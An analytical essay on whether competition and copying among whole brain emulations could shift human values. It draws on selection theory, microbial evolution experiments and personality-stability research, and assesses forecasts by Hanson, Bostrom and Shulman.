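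Emulations don't fit neatly into either category. Copying produces new individuals, as reproduction does, but the kinds of people left after a round of competition are always a subset of those present before it. Hodgson and Knudsen define subset selection by elimination, whereas a losing clan might survive at a tiny share. A share that small hardly affects average values.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of its individual members. Selection may explain why humans in general have opposable thumbs, but you have them because of your genes and your development. By the same reasoning, competition among emulations explains why 90 per cent of the lawyers are patient, but each copy is patient because Ana was patient when she was scanned.

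Part of the disagreement depends on how we identify an individual. A client might ask why "my lawyer" is so patient. If the client means this particular copy, the answer is Ana's life before the scan. If the client means whoever holds the post, competition is part of the answer, because a copy of a less patient template might have filled it.

Karen Neander replied to Sober that selection does more than this because it is cumulative. When selection makes a useful trait common, a further improvement is more likely to arise in an individual that already has the trait. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, restates her example of a lottery ticket with seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. Matching the winning ticket takes about 22 billion attempts on average if all seven numbers are guessed afresh each time, but only about 76 if every correct number is kept and the others are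 redrawn.

A variation on the lottery shows that Neander's argument requires the copies to change. Suppose a printer produces 1,000 random tickets. The best will most likely match three of the seven numbers, so suppose that exactly one ticket does and none does better. A selector throws away the rest and makes 1,000 copies of it. If the printer then redraws one randomly chosen number on each copy, about 19 copies will match four. Without the sorting and copying, the same redraw on the original tickets would have produced an expected 0.02 or so tickets matching four. Sorting has therefore raised the expected number about 1,000-fold, as her argument implies. But if the printer redraws nothing, every copy still matches three numbers, however many copies there are.

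Lederberg used similar reasoning in 1959 to explain the cells that made two antibodies. Cohn and Lennox's method might have favoured such cells if they had immunised their rabbits against one virus and then the other. The first immunisation would multiply the cells that matched the first virus, leaving many more in which a further mutation could produce a match for the second. This explanation also depends on mutation continuing after the first round of selection.

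Neander's reply therefore gives no reason to think that competition can produce new traits in a fixed pool, and the two sides have little left to disagree about. Sober accepts that adaptations arise through cumulative selection. Birch (2012) notes in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* that someone on Sober's side can also accept that selection helps explain how a new type of trait arises in a population. Neither claim applies to a fixed pool, because no new types arise there.

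Arthur also describes Neander's comparison of repeated sorting with a stack of sieves. Beads fall through finer and finer meshes until only the smallest reach the bottom. The last sieve alone would have given the same result, although the sequence looks like gradual progress. Likewise, if employers' preferences stay the same, many rounds of competition within a fixed pool give the same result as copying only the winning template from the start.

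In Arthur's model, a single ticket, without a population, can reach the target if its numbers keep changing, correct numbers tend to last longer than wrong ones, and new matches appear at least as fast as errors undo old ones. So a workforce made up entirely of Ana's copies could still adapt, as long as the copies changed in ways that later copies inherited.

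## When does copying begin to supply new variation?

New variation appears when someone copies a worker instead of the original scan, because the new copies inherit any changes since the scan, including changes in the worker's values. Selection among these changes can move average values beyond the limits of a fixed pool. How far they move depends on how much adults change and whether the changes last. On fairly generous assumptions, picking the best of 100 slightly different copies seven times in a row would shift a value about as far as selecting among 1,000 templates.

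### Copying the worker instead of the scan

The transmission term of the Price equation, which covers changes inside clans, was zero as long as every copy kept its template's values. Suppose Ana's clan again grows from a third of the workforce to 90 per cent, but this time the work makes her copies more devoted to the value in question, which raises their average score from +1 to +1.2. If employers make the next batch from these experienced copies, the transmission term is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Sorting adds 0.89, so the average reaches 1.07, higher than anyone in the original pool scored.

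If employers go back to Ana's original scan, the next batch starts at +1 again, and the extra 0.18 lasts only as long as the experienced workers do.

Copies can also change in different directions, so selection can act within a clan. Suppose half of Ana's copies drift down to +0.9 and half drift up to +1.1, so the clan's average stays at +1. If employers copy only the +1.1 half, the clan's next average is +1.1. Price's covariance gives the same increase when it is calculated over individual copies instead of clans. The relative copying rates are 0 and 2, and their covariance with the scores is 0.1.

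### Bacteria and yeast that started from one cell

Biologists have watched populations adapt from a single clone. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, each from one cell, and the founding cells were genetically almost identical. Every day his laboratory moved 1 per cent of each population into fresh broth, which allowed between six and seven generations of growth. The researchers also froze samples so they could revive the ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. The descendants' average fitness was about 37 per cent higher than the ancestors' after 2,000 generations and about 70 per cent higher after 50,000, and all of that gain depended on new mutations.

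In *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking* (2015), Levy, Blundell and colleagues followed the early part of this process much more closely in yeast. They inserted about 500,000 random DNA barcodes, short sequences that mark a cell and all its descendants, into a population grown from one cell. They grew the barcoded yeast as two separate populations for about 168 generations and counted the barcodes at intervals. If a barcode became common faster than luck could explain, its lineage had gained a beneficial mutation.

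In one of the two populations, about 25,000 beneficial mutations had become established by generation 112, and average fitness was more than 5 per cent above the ancestor's. Some of these mutations had arisen before the experiment began, during the roughly 48 generations of growth needed to insert the barcodes. About 6,000 barcoded lineages spread in both populations, so their beneficial mutations had probably arisen before the researchers separated the two. The supposedly uniform yeast had therefore contained thousands of beneficial variants from the start.

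An employer could use the same design to test whether a pool of emulations had stayed fixed. If two workforces started from the same saved files, a shift caused by differences among the files would tend to appear in both, while a shift caused by chance events in the copies' lives would usually appear in only one. The test would fail if both workforces shared working conditions that changed everyone in the same way.

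For about 80 generations, fitness rose almost in step in the two yeast populations, as thousands of mutations that each added 2 to 5 per cent spread. By generation 112, about 100 mutations that each added more than 10 per cent were driving the increase. Such mutations are rare, so their timing depended on luck, and the two populations began to differ. Gresham, in *Meeting Report*, describes later work by Michael Desai, who kept adding new barcodes as the yeast evolved. That work supports the idea that a less fit lineage can take the lead by gaining one very useful mutation. A clan that was losing to Ana's could overtake it in the same way, if one of its copies found a much better way of working and employers copied that one.

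New variation would arise much more often in emulations than in yeast. Levy and colleagues estimate that mutations that raise fitness by more than 5 per cent arose about once per million cells per generation. Their populations never fell below about 70 million cells, so roughly 70 such mutations would have appeared in each generation. In a population of 100 cells, one would have appeared only once in thousands of generations. But experience changes every worker, so even 100 copies of Ana would soon differ. These differences may not last as long as mutations, which usually stay in the genome, because what a person learns or comes to believe may fade.

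### Experience and deliberate training

Ordinary work would make copies differ even if nobody planned it. Debating the bioethicist James Hughes in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson leaned towards thinking that copies diverge quickly enough to count morally as separate individuals rather than mainly as members of a clan. He added that nobody should be very confident about such opinions.

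This divergence drives the second stage in Hanson's 1994 essay, when values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Hanson does not expect these changes to be slow. Experimenters could try crude treatments on copies, such as drugs or even torture, and start again from the same saved state whenever a treatment failed. He does not advocate this, and he suspects human values are flexible enough that nobody would need to do it. He also thinks that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest, including in its values.

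Age could eventually stop the process. Hanson suggests that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, emulations might go mad or lose the ability to learn. Employers would then have to train copies from younger backups. Each round of inherited change starts from an older mind than the last, so a lineage could go through only a limited number of rounds before somebody had to return to an earlier state.

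Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a more systematic procedure:

1. An organisation makes thousands or millions of copies of one emulation.
2. It teaches them in different ways.
3. It tests how well they perform.
4. It builds the next template from the copies or teaching methods that did best, and deletes the rest to free up computers.
5. It repeats the process with the new template.

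If the organisation saves the best copy to get better workers, it also saves any change in values that came with the training. Some teaching methods might work only on the person they were developed for, but one that worked on anyone and also altered values could move many clans in the same direction with no selection between them. Engineers could add further variation by editing the emulated brains, as Shulman also suggests, or by scanning more people.

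### How much adults change

Psychologists measure the stability of a trait by testing the same people twice. The retest correlation, r, is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first score is no guide to the second. To turn r into an amount of change, suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 1 on both occasions. The best straight-line prediction of a person's later score is r times the starting score z, so

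later score = r × z + change

where the change is uncorrelated with z. The variances on the right must add up to 1, so the variance of the change is 1 − r², and its spread is √(1 − r²).

A correlation of r = 0.9 sounds like near-perfect stability, but it leaves a spread of √0.19, or 0.44, which is a lot of change. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people end up more than half a standard deviation from their predicted score. The prediction also moves slightly towards the human average, so someone who starts at +2 is predicted to score +1.8 later.

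The formula requires the true correlation, free of measurement error. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and nobody changes, the observed correlation will be 0.7, and the formula will give a spread of 0.71 even though the real spread is zero.

*Personality Over Time* (2021), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, pools early studies and estimates a one-year correlation of 0.96 for personality, which implies about 0.65 over ten years if change continues at a constant rate. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, found that stability increases through early life but increases little after 25. By that measure, a template scanned at 50 would not be much more settled than one scanned at 30.

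Values seem to change by a similar amount. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The importance they gave a value in 2008 correlated on average at 0.44 with the importance they gave it in 2020. Without a correction for measurement error, the formula gives a spread of 0.90. The correlation was already down to 0.53 after one year, and most of that early drop was probably measurement error. If it was all error, and the error stayed the same size, the true 12-year correlation is 0.44/0.53, or about 0.83, and the spread is 0.56. Any real change during the first year would make the spread larger. The youngest generation changed most, with a 12-year correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.47 for baby boomers.

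Whether this drift continues or levels off matters a great deal. Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) cites a model in which about 70 per cent of the reliable variance in personality is a lasting trait, so r never falls below about 0.7. The table compares this with steady drift. Both cases start from a one-year correlation of 0.96, and in the levelling-off case the other 30 per cent of the variance fades at a constant rate.

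| Years of experience | r if drift continues | Spread | r if drift levels off | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

If drift continues, after 50 years of experience a copy would be barely more like its template than a stranger is. An emulation running 100 times faster than a human would go through those 50 years in six months.

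The evidence from long studies is mixed. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed measures of risk appetite from 579,114 respondents. Using a model that separates measurement error from real change, it found some change but also long-term stability, as others have found for personality. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* found much less stability, with estimates for six characteristics ranging from −0.16 to 0.26 over 63 years. However, teachers gave the first ratings, the participants and people who knew them gave the later ones, and the margins of error were wide. The study also began in adolescence, when people change faster. It is therefore weak evidence that a 40-year-old's values would change as much.

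Most people change in some of the same ways as they age, so a whole clan's average would shift without any selection. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panel studies covering 166,971 people and found that between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations and conscientiousness rises by 0.48. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German studies lasting 18 and 26 years and found that as people get older, they care more about others, security and tradition, and less about success and power. Emulations might not change in the same ways, because some of these changes may result from events such as becoming a parent, which few workers in Hanson's scenario would experience.

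There is less evidence about deliberate change. Wright and colleagues found that average traits shift by at most about 0.11 standard deviations from one year of age to the next, and they describe such shifts as similar in size to those in studies of people trying to change their personalities. Smallenbroek and colleagues summarise a study of English police trainees that measured values before training and nine months after it. The results suggested that people who already hold a value are more likely to develop it further than those with opposing values. If that holds generally, training would strengthen a clan's existing values more easily than it would reverse them. But none of these researchers tried thousands of methods on identical people and kept the best, so Shulman's procedure could well achieve more.

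Hanson's other source of change, extreme circumstances, is hard to study. *Genetic Correlates of Psychological Responses to the COVID-19 Crisis* tested young British twins twice, two years apart, with the pandemic in between. Across a wide range of measures, the average correlation between the two tests was 0.48, or about 0.68 after correction for measurement error, which implies a spread of 0.74. That is far more than the table shows for two years of drift. But the measures included symptoms such as anxiety and depression, which come and go, and the participants were at an age when people change quickly anyway.

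Identical twins show how much people with the same genes can differ. *Nuanced HEXACO* (Henry, Baker and colleagues, 2024) combined twin samples from four countries and looked at answers to single personality questions. After correction for error, genes typically accounted for about 46 per cent of the differences between people, and growing up in the same home for almost none. Identical twins' answers should therefore correlate at about 0.46, and the typical gap between twins should be about three-quarters of the gap between two strangers. Hanson says that twins who live together differ much more than twins raised apart, and he takes this as evidence that members of a copy family would try to be different. The results of Henry and colleagues fit a weaker claim, that sharing a home does little to make twins alike.

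Copies would probably diverge more slowly than twins do. Twins develop separately from before birth, whereas two copies of Ana start with the same adult brain and memories. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about biological clones, predicts considerable disagreement within each clan over politics and religion because genes have only a modest influence on them, but copies of Ana would start out agreeing about both.

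The retest figures describe change in different people, so they also need some adjustment. Copies of one person would probably react alike to similar events, so they might spread out less than the formula implies. Employers could spread them out more by training each copy differently.

### Seven rounds of choosing the best copy

Suppose that in each round an employer starts 100 copies from one saved state and lets them work until their scores for both productivity and some value have a fairly modest spread of 0.2 human standard deviations. That spread corresponds to a true retest correlation of 0.98, or about six months of change given the one-year correlation of 0.96. The employer then saves the most productive copy and makes the next 100 from it.

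On average, the best of 100 is 2.51 within-clan standard deviations ahead of the rest, which comes to 2.51 × 0.2 = 0.50 human standard deviations of productivity. If a change in the value has a correlation of 0.2 with a change in productivity, the value moves by

0.2 × 2.51 × 0.2 = 0.10 per round

After seven rounds, the value has moved by 0.70, slightly more than the 0.65 we would expect from sorting 1,000 templates. The rounds take three and a half years of the copies' time, or about two weeks of calendar time if the copies run 100 times faster than humans.

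These are averages, and any one clan could differ from them considerably. Each new template is a single copy chosen for its productivity, so its value score also includes a random change of nearly 0.2. Over seven rounds, these changes add up to a spread of about 0.5, which leaves roughly a 1 in 11 chance that the value ends up lower than it began. A value with no link to productivity would drift about as much, in either direction.

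The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. Each row changes one of them.

| Assumption | Shift in the first round | Rounds needed to pass 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.10 | 7 |
| The best of 10 copies instead of 100 | 0.06 | 11 |
| A within-clan spread of 0.1 | 0.05 | 13 |
| One test per copy, with luck twice as large as the real differences | 0.04 | 15 |
| Half of the accumulated change fades each round | 0.10 | Never (levels off at 0.20) |
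| Every round starts from the original scan | 0.10 | Never (returns to 0) |

An employer could largely avoid the problem of luck by saving all 100 states and testing several copies of each. Fading is harder to avoid, because if people tend to return to a lasting trait level, a copy chosen for an unusual state may go back to normal. In this example, the value can pass 0.65 only if at least 85 per cent of the accumulated change survives each round.

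The correlation of 0.2 is the most doubtful assumption, because it comes from comparisons between people. Conscientious people tend to do better at work, but Ana might not do any better if she became more conscientious. She might already be as careful as the job requires, or the extra care might slow her down. Researchers would have to measure how a person's output changes when their values change. If the two are unrelated, values will only wander randomly under selection for productivity.

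The illustration also becomes unbelievable if we extend it far enough. Starting from an average person, the value would take 33 rounds to pass +3.24, the expected score of the most extreme member of a pool of 1,000. By then productivity would have risen by more than 16 standard deviations, and the copies would probably have run out of ways to improve long before that. Inherited change could therefore plausibly match what sorting usually achieves, but it probably couldn't carry a value beyond the most extreme human in the pool unless that value were much more closely linked to productivity.

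### Returning to a saved state

Shulman also describes the opposite procedure, which restores the fixed pool. An organisation saves one state of an emulation and examines it exhaustively, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. It then runs copies of that state and replaces them with fresh ones before their values can diverge. In his account, tightly cooperating groups of copies would accept being deleted and replaced in this way.

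The more often the organisation replaces the workers, the closer they stay to the saved state. If drift is steady and the one-year correlation is 0.96, copies have a spread of about 0.28 after a year, 0.08 after a month and 0.04 after a week. The drift does not accumulate across replacements, because every replacement starts from the same file.

Frequent replacement can also raise output. Shulman points out that people's productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An employer could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Choosing that moment selects among the states of one person's life, and it might favour an unusual mood. But the employer chooses only once, so every later copy starts in the same mood.

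The drawback is that the copies forget what they learn. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state after a worker has acquired the necessary knowledge. Each new state also includes any other changes since the last one. If a law firm replaced its lawyers with fresh copies every week but updated the template every year to keep up with the law, the lawyers' values would stay steady within each year but could still drift from one year to the next.

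If the firm could measure values, it could slow that drift with little loss in productivity gains. Suppose it trains 100 copies as in the illustration, excludes the 50 whose value scores have moved furthest from the template's, and saves the most productive of the other 50. The gain in productivity per round falls from 0.50 to about 0.44, while the average shift in the value falls from 0.10 to about 0.01. This works only for values that the firm thinks to measure and that copies cannot hide. Other values would continue to change with each new template.

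## Which forecasts of changed values need more than sorting?

Several well-known forecasts about emulations could largely come true just because employers copied some people more than others. The simplest, on the forum reference page *Whole brain emulation*, is that the values of the most-copied emulations will come to dominate, which requires only sorting. At the other extreme, the forecast that complete human minds will disappear requires minds unlike any scanned person's, so a fixed pool would rule it out. Sorting could start, but perhaps not complete, a shift towards workers who never rest or clans whose members sacrifice themselves for the group.

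### Mindless outsourcers

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes two ways competition could destroy what people value while wealth and technology keep advancing. He uses them to argue that we have little reason to trust evolution to lead somewhere good, but doesn't predict that either will happen.

In the scenario he calls "the mindless outsourcers", people become emulations and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. An emulation that can rent a better arithmetic module stops doing its own sums. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to run its life. Cheaper rivals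 gradually replace emulations that insist on doing these things themselves. Eventually there may be no complete human minds left, and perhaps nobody conscious, in an economy far more complex than today's.

Sorting can supply people who are willing to outsource. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would gladly do so if it helped them multiply. But sorting can't supply the modules, because the smallest thing anyone can copy from a fixed pool is a whole person. If Ana pays someone in the pool to do her accounts, she gets a copy of Ben, who is as complete a person as she is. The result is an extreme division of labour among human minds.

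Modules would remove the limits of a fixed pool much as sexual reproduction did for the Illinois maize. If engineers could divide each of 1,000 templates into ten interchangeable modules, they could assemble 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, different minds. Bostrom warns that such combinations could have unexpected effects.

The scenario might fail even if modules existed. A mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside. If so, human-sized minds could remain the most efficient. Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), Kaj Sotala lists our inability to become mindless outsourcers among the human limits that technology may remove.

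Engineers could also create a new kind of mind by averaging scanned brains. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma by setting many of her parameters to the average across thousands of scanned brains. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. Nobody knows how such settings combine to produce values, so a mind built this way might have values outside the pool's range, even though an average of the pool's value scores always falls within it.

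New variation could also arise by accident. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that small errors in an emulated brain's learning rules could alter a person much as long-term drug use does. If every emulation ran on the same faulty software, the errors could change every clan.

### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. He lists 14 activities that people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, dancing, friendship and sport. Enjoying them helped our ancestors, but the fittest worker of the future might do only repetitive drudgery.

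Sorting could bring about part of this, because people already differ in how much leisure they want. Bostrom himself says that even if engineers prevented every copying error, anyone in the original population who would give up leisure to multiply would come to dominate. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, also mentions that employers would probably select people who like working.

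However, someone who doesn't want holidays is much easier to find than someone who wants nothing except work. Suppose that one person in five cares little for any given activity on Bostrom's list, and that these tastes are unrelated. Only about one person alive would care little for all 14, and a random pool of 1,000 would have about one chance in 6 million of including such a person. The real number of such people is probably higher, since a person who takes no pleasure in one thing often takes none in others. But some of them would be severely depressed, and employers would be unlikely to copy them.

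Scott Alexander, reviewing Hanson's book in 2016 in *Book Review*, expects employers to go further by editing minds. They could suppress sexual desire, simulate stimulants to keep attention from wandering, and take control of the brain's reward centres. The resulting workers might be unable to want anything beyond their current task. These edits go beyond sorting, such as copying people who need little leisure, because they would create workers unlike anyone in the pool.

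Hanson doubts that such workers would be the most productive. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he argues that breaks raise output however motivated people are, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships. He adds that many of the people we admire most are workaholics, and he offers no assurances about the long term. His argument is more convincing for minds that can only be copied whole than for minds that can be edited. An employer who can only copy Ana has to accept her daydreaming along with her insights, but one who could edit her might switch off the daydreaming for routine tasks.

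Bostrom also considers whether play might survive as a way to show off ability, like a peacock's tail. He is sceptical, partly because many such displays serve to attract mates, and copies don't need mates to reproduce. Auditors could also verify a worker's abilities using fewer resources. A clan would have even less reason to show off, since an employer could look up how thousands of other copies of Ana had performed.

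Fun can disappear without any change in values. Ana's copies might love dancing but never get an hour off to do it. Bostrom notes that people who care about such things might survive only by permanently suppressing those desires. A fixed pool would then preserve the desire to dance but not the dancing, which could make the copies' lives worse. Whether they would suffer depends on who they are, and Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging this by imagining ourselves in their place.

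### What a world authority would have to control

Bostrom considers two remedies: preventing undesirable kinds of mind from arising, and changing what the economy rewards. He thinks prevention can't work alone, because people who would give up leisure to multiply already exist and would somehow have to disappear. If only a few people were scanned, it would be enough to leave such people out, but a single employer who scanned one anyway could reintroduce the problem.

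He therefore proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind we value. A similar tax could protect leisure. Suppose Ben's copies spend a tenth of their paid time on play and Ana's spend none, but the two clans are otherwise equally good. Ben's work then costs about 11 per cent more. A slightly larger tax on the work of Ana's copies would make Ben's clan cheaper.

Bostrom gives three reasons not to leave the survival of playful minds to the people who care about it. They might lose their property to more productive rivals, who could seize it or change the law to take it. Their own values might drift. And although many people may want playful minds to exist in the distant future, each has an incentive to let somebody else pay for them.

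The tax would also have to apply everywhere. Suppose half the world's economy imposes it and doubles every 33 days, while the other half doubles every 30. After six years, the taxed half would be a hundredth the size of the other. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that includes its own enforcement. He acknowledges that an oppressive singleton might become permanent.

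To prevent mindless outsourcing, the singleton would mainly have to control technology. It would need rules about who may take an emulated mind apart and what they may build from the pieces, and it would have to monitor any computer powerful enough to run the result. If it kept the pool fixed, it would have no modules to tax.

Keeping the pool fixed would do much less to prevent a future of all work and no fun. To prevent it, the singleton would have to regulate ordinary business, including working hours and how many copies employers make of each person. It could limit clan size by checking a register of copies, but to guarantee leisure it would have to know how the copies spend their time.

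### Groups that sacrifice their members

In his 2010 paper, Shulman forecasts "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects these groups to dominate an unregulated market because their members would accept deletion whenever it made the group more productive.

Superorganisms could also take risks in war that other societies would avoid. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. If each citizen cares mainly about surviving, attacking would be a disaster. A superorganism could regard its losses as routine deletions, rebuild the hardware and make new copies, recovering its numbers after only 3.3 doublings.

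Shulman argues that some people already have suitable attitudes. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. People who think a copy wouldn't be them might still accept deletion for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die once for her country might do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her life's projects.

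The survey is weak evidence about how people would behave, and as Shulman points out, it asked about a person's successor, not a sibling copy. But sorting needs only a few suitable people in the pool.

Training could then strengthen those attitudes. Shulman notes that even someone who cares only about her own future copies would have a reason to use it. If Ana cares equally about two copies she is about to make, she will want them to care equally about each other. Such training adds new variation, but a superorganism might need little training because frequent resets would already keep its members' values alike. A fixed pool might therefore make superorganisms more stable.

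Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has serious drawbacks. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty tends to be strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones. As members adapt to different jobs, their values may diverge. A group could avoid this by using short-lived copies of a single version, but it would then lose much of what its members learn. There may be no way to merge a lawyer's experience and a plumber's into one mind, and the version that does best across all jobs may be much worse at any one of them than a specialist.

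He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains. Ana could agree before copying that a copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Some selection would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a group does. Clans would need property law anyway to protect themselves from other clans, so applying it among Ana's own copies would take little extra effort.

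Suppose specialists produce 100 units an hour and a single all-purpose version produces 80. The single version is worth using only if it saves more than 20 units an hour in contracts, supervision and policing. A superorganism could store a separate version for each job, but it would have to test every version, and their values might differ.

Hanson's case is weakest where no court can enforce a contract, as between hostile states. Shulman suggests that superorganisms could enforce treaties there with inspection teams made up of copies from each side. Resetting the inspectors regularly would stop them from taking military secrets home. Enough of these treaties could produce a singleton of the kind Bostrom wants, or a permanent tyranny. Hanson expects clans trained from the same version to coordinate a little better than other groups, but sees no reason to expect this to produce a single world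 power.

### Could competition keep values humane?

Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk he gave in December 2025. He argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats all evolved under harsh competition because groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. Competing AIs might therefore develop similar values, but only if none is too powerful for the others to restrain, all can gain from trade, and all remember how others have behaved. They must also be unable to calculate the best moment to cheat, so that simple rules such as "don't steal" remain useful.

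This argument depends on new and more cooperative types continuing to appear, though the starting minds need not be human. In a fixed pool, selection could only make the cooperative people already in it more common. That might be enough, since most people cooperate much of the time.

But copying could undermine Millidge's conditions. If Ana's copies make up 90 per cent of the workforce and act together, they outnumber everyone else nine to one. Reputation would also work differently, because a copy that exists for an hour will never deal with the same client again and so has little to lose by cheating, unless it cares what happens to the rest of its clan.

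Another hope, that real people would have consciences and would unite against the worst among them, depends more on the human pool. Roger Dearnaley objects in his 2023 essay *3. Uploading* that having human desires is very different from caring about other people's desires. Stalin, for example, had human desires. Much of Dearnaley's fear concerns emulations that make themselves far more intelligent, which a fixed pool would rule out. But a clan could also gain power through numbers, and the pool might well include someone who would abuse that power.

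Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025) distinguishes two ways competition can go wrong. In an arms race, every side might prefer to spend less but be unable to reach an agreement, so the outcome is bad even though nobody's values have changed. In other cases, some values have a built-in advantage, as with the "locusts" Carlsmith imagines, which want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. A pool of scanned people probably contains nobody so single-minded. But it could easily contain people with some of the milder advantages he lists, such as a willingness to lie or a lack of concern about what their successors will value, and sorting could make such people common.

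The most serious threat to a pool of copied people may be competition from purpose-built AI. The 2026 memo on emulation argues that such AI would do almost any mental work better and more cheaply, because the brain evolved under physical constraints that engineers can avoid. A firm that used only copies of people would then lose to one that used such AI, unless something protected it. The memo also expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person would remain trustworthy in circumstances so unlike ordinary life.

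### A strange society of ordinary people

A society can behave unlike any today even if every member has values well within the human range. Alexander observes that even if 99 per cent of people were morally horrified by something, an economy of emulations could still do it by copying the 1 per cent who don't mind.

Copying can change how a group behaves even when the people copied have common traits. Suppose one person in ten would refuse to take part in a fraud. A firm with 20 randomly chosen employees has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one who would refuse. If the firm instead employs 20 copies of someone who, like the other nine in ten, would go along with it, nobody refuses and fraud becomes much easier to organise. Similarly, many people today have no children, but a society in which nobody had any would be unlike any that exists.

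Working life could change radically without any selection. Alexander describes an emulation who is on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes 1,000 copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in a good mood. Yet the emulation and the copies together spend about 99.9 per cent of their experienced time working. The employer could do this with a typical person, whose values would stay the same.

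| Forecast | Variation it needs | Does a fixed pool block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The most-copied people's values dominate | Differences among existing templates | No |
| Mindless outsourcers (Bostrom) | Separate mental modules and new kinds of mind | Yes |
| All work and no fun (Bostrom) | People who will give up leisure; edited minds for the extreme version | Only the extreme version |
| Self-sacrificing groups (Shulman) | People who accept deletion for a shared aim; training could strengthen this | No, though it limits the training |
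| New cooperative values evolve (*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*) | A continuing supply of new types | Yes, but existing cooperative people can still spread |
| Ordinary people form an unfamiliar society | None beyond existing people | No |
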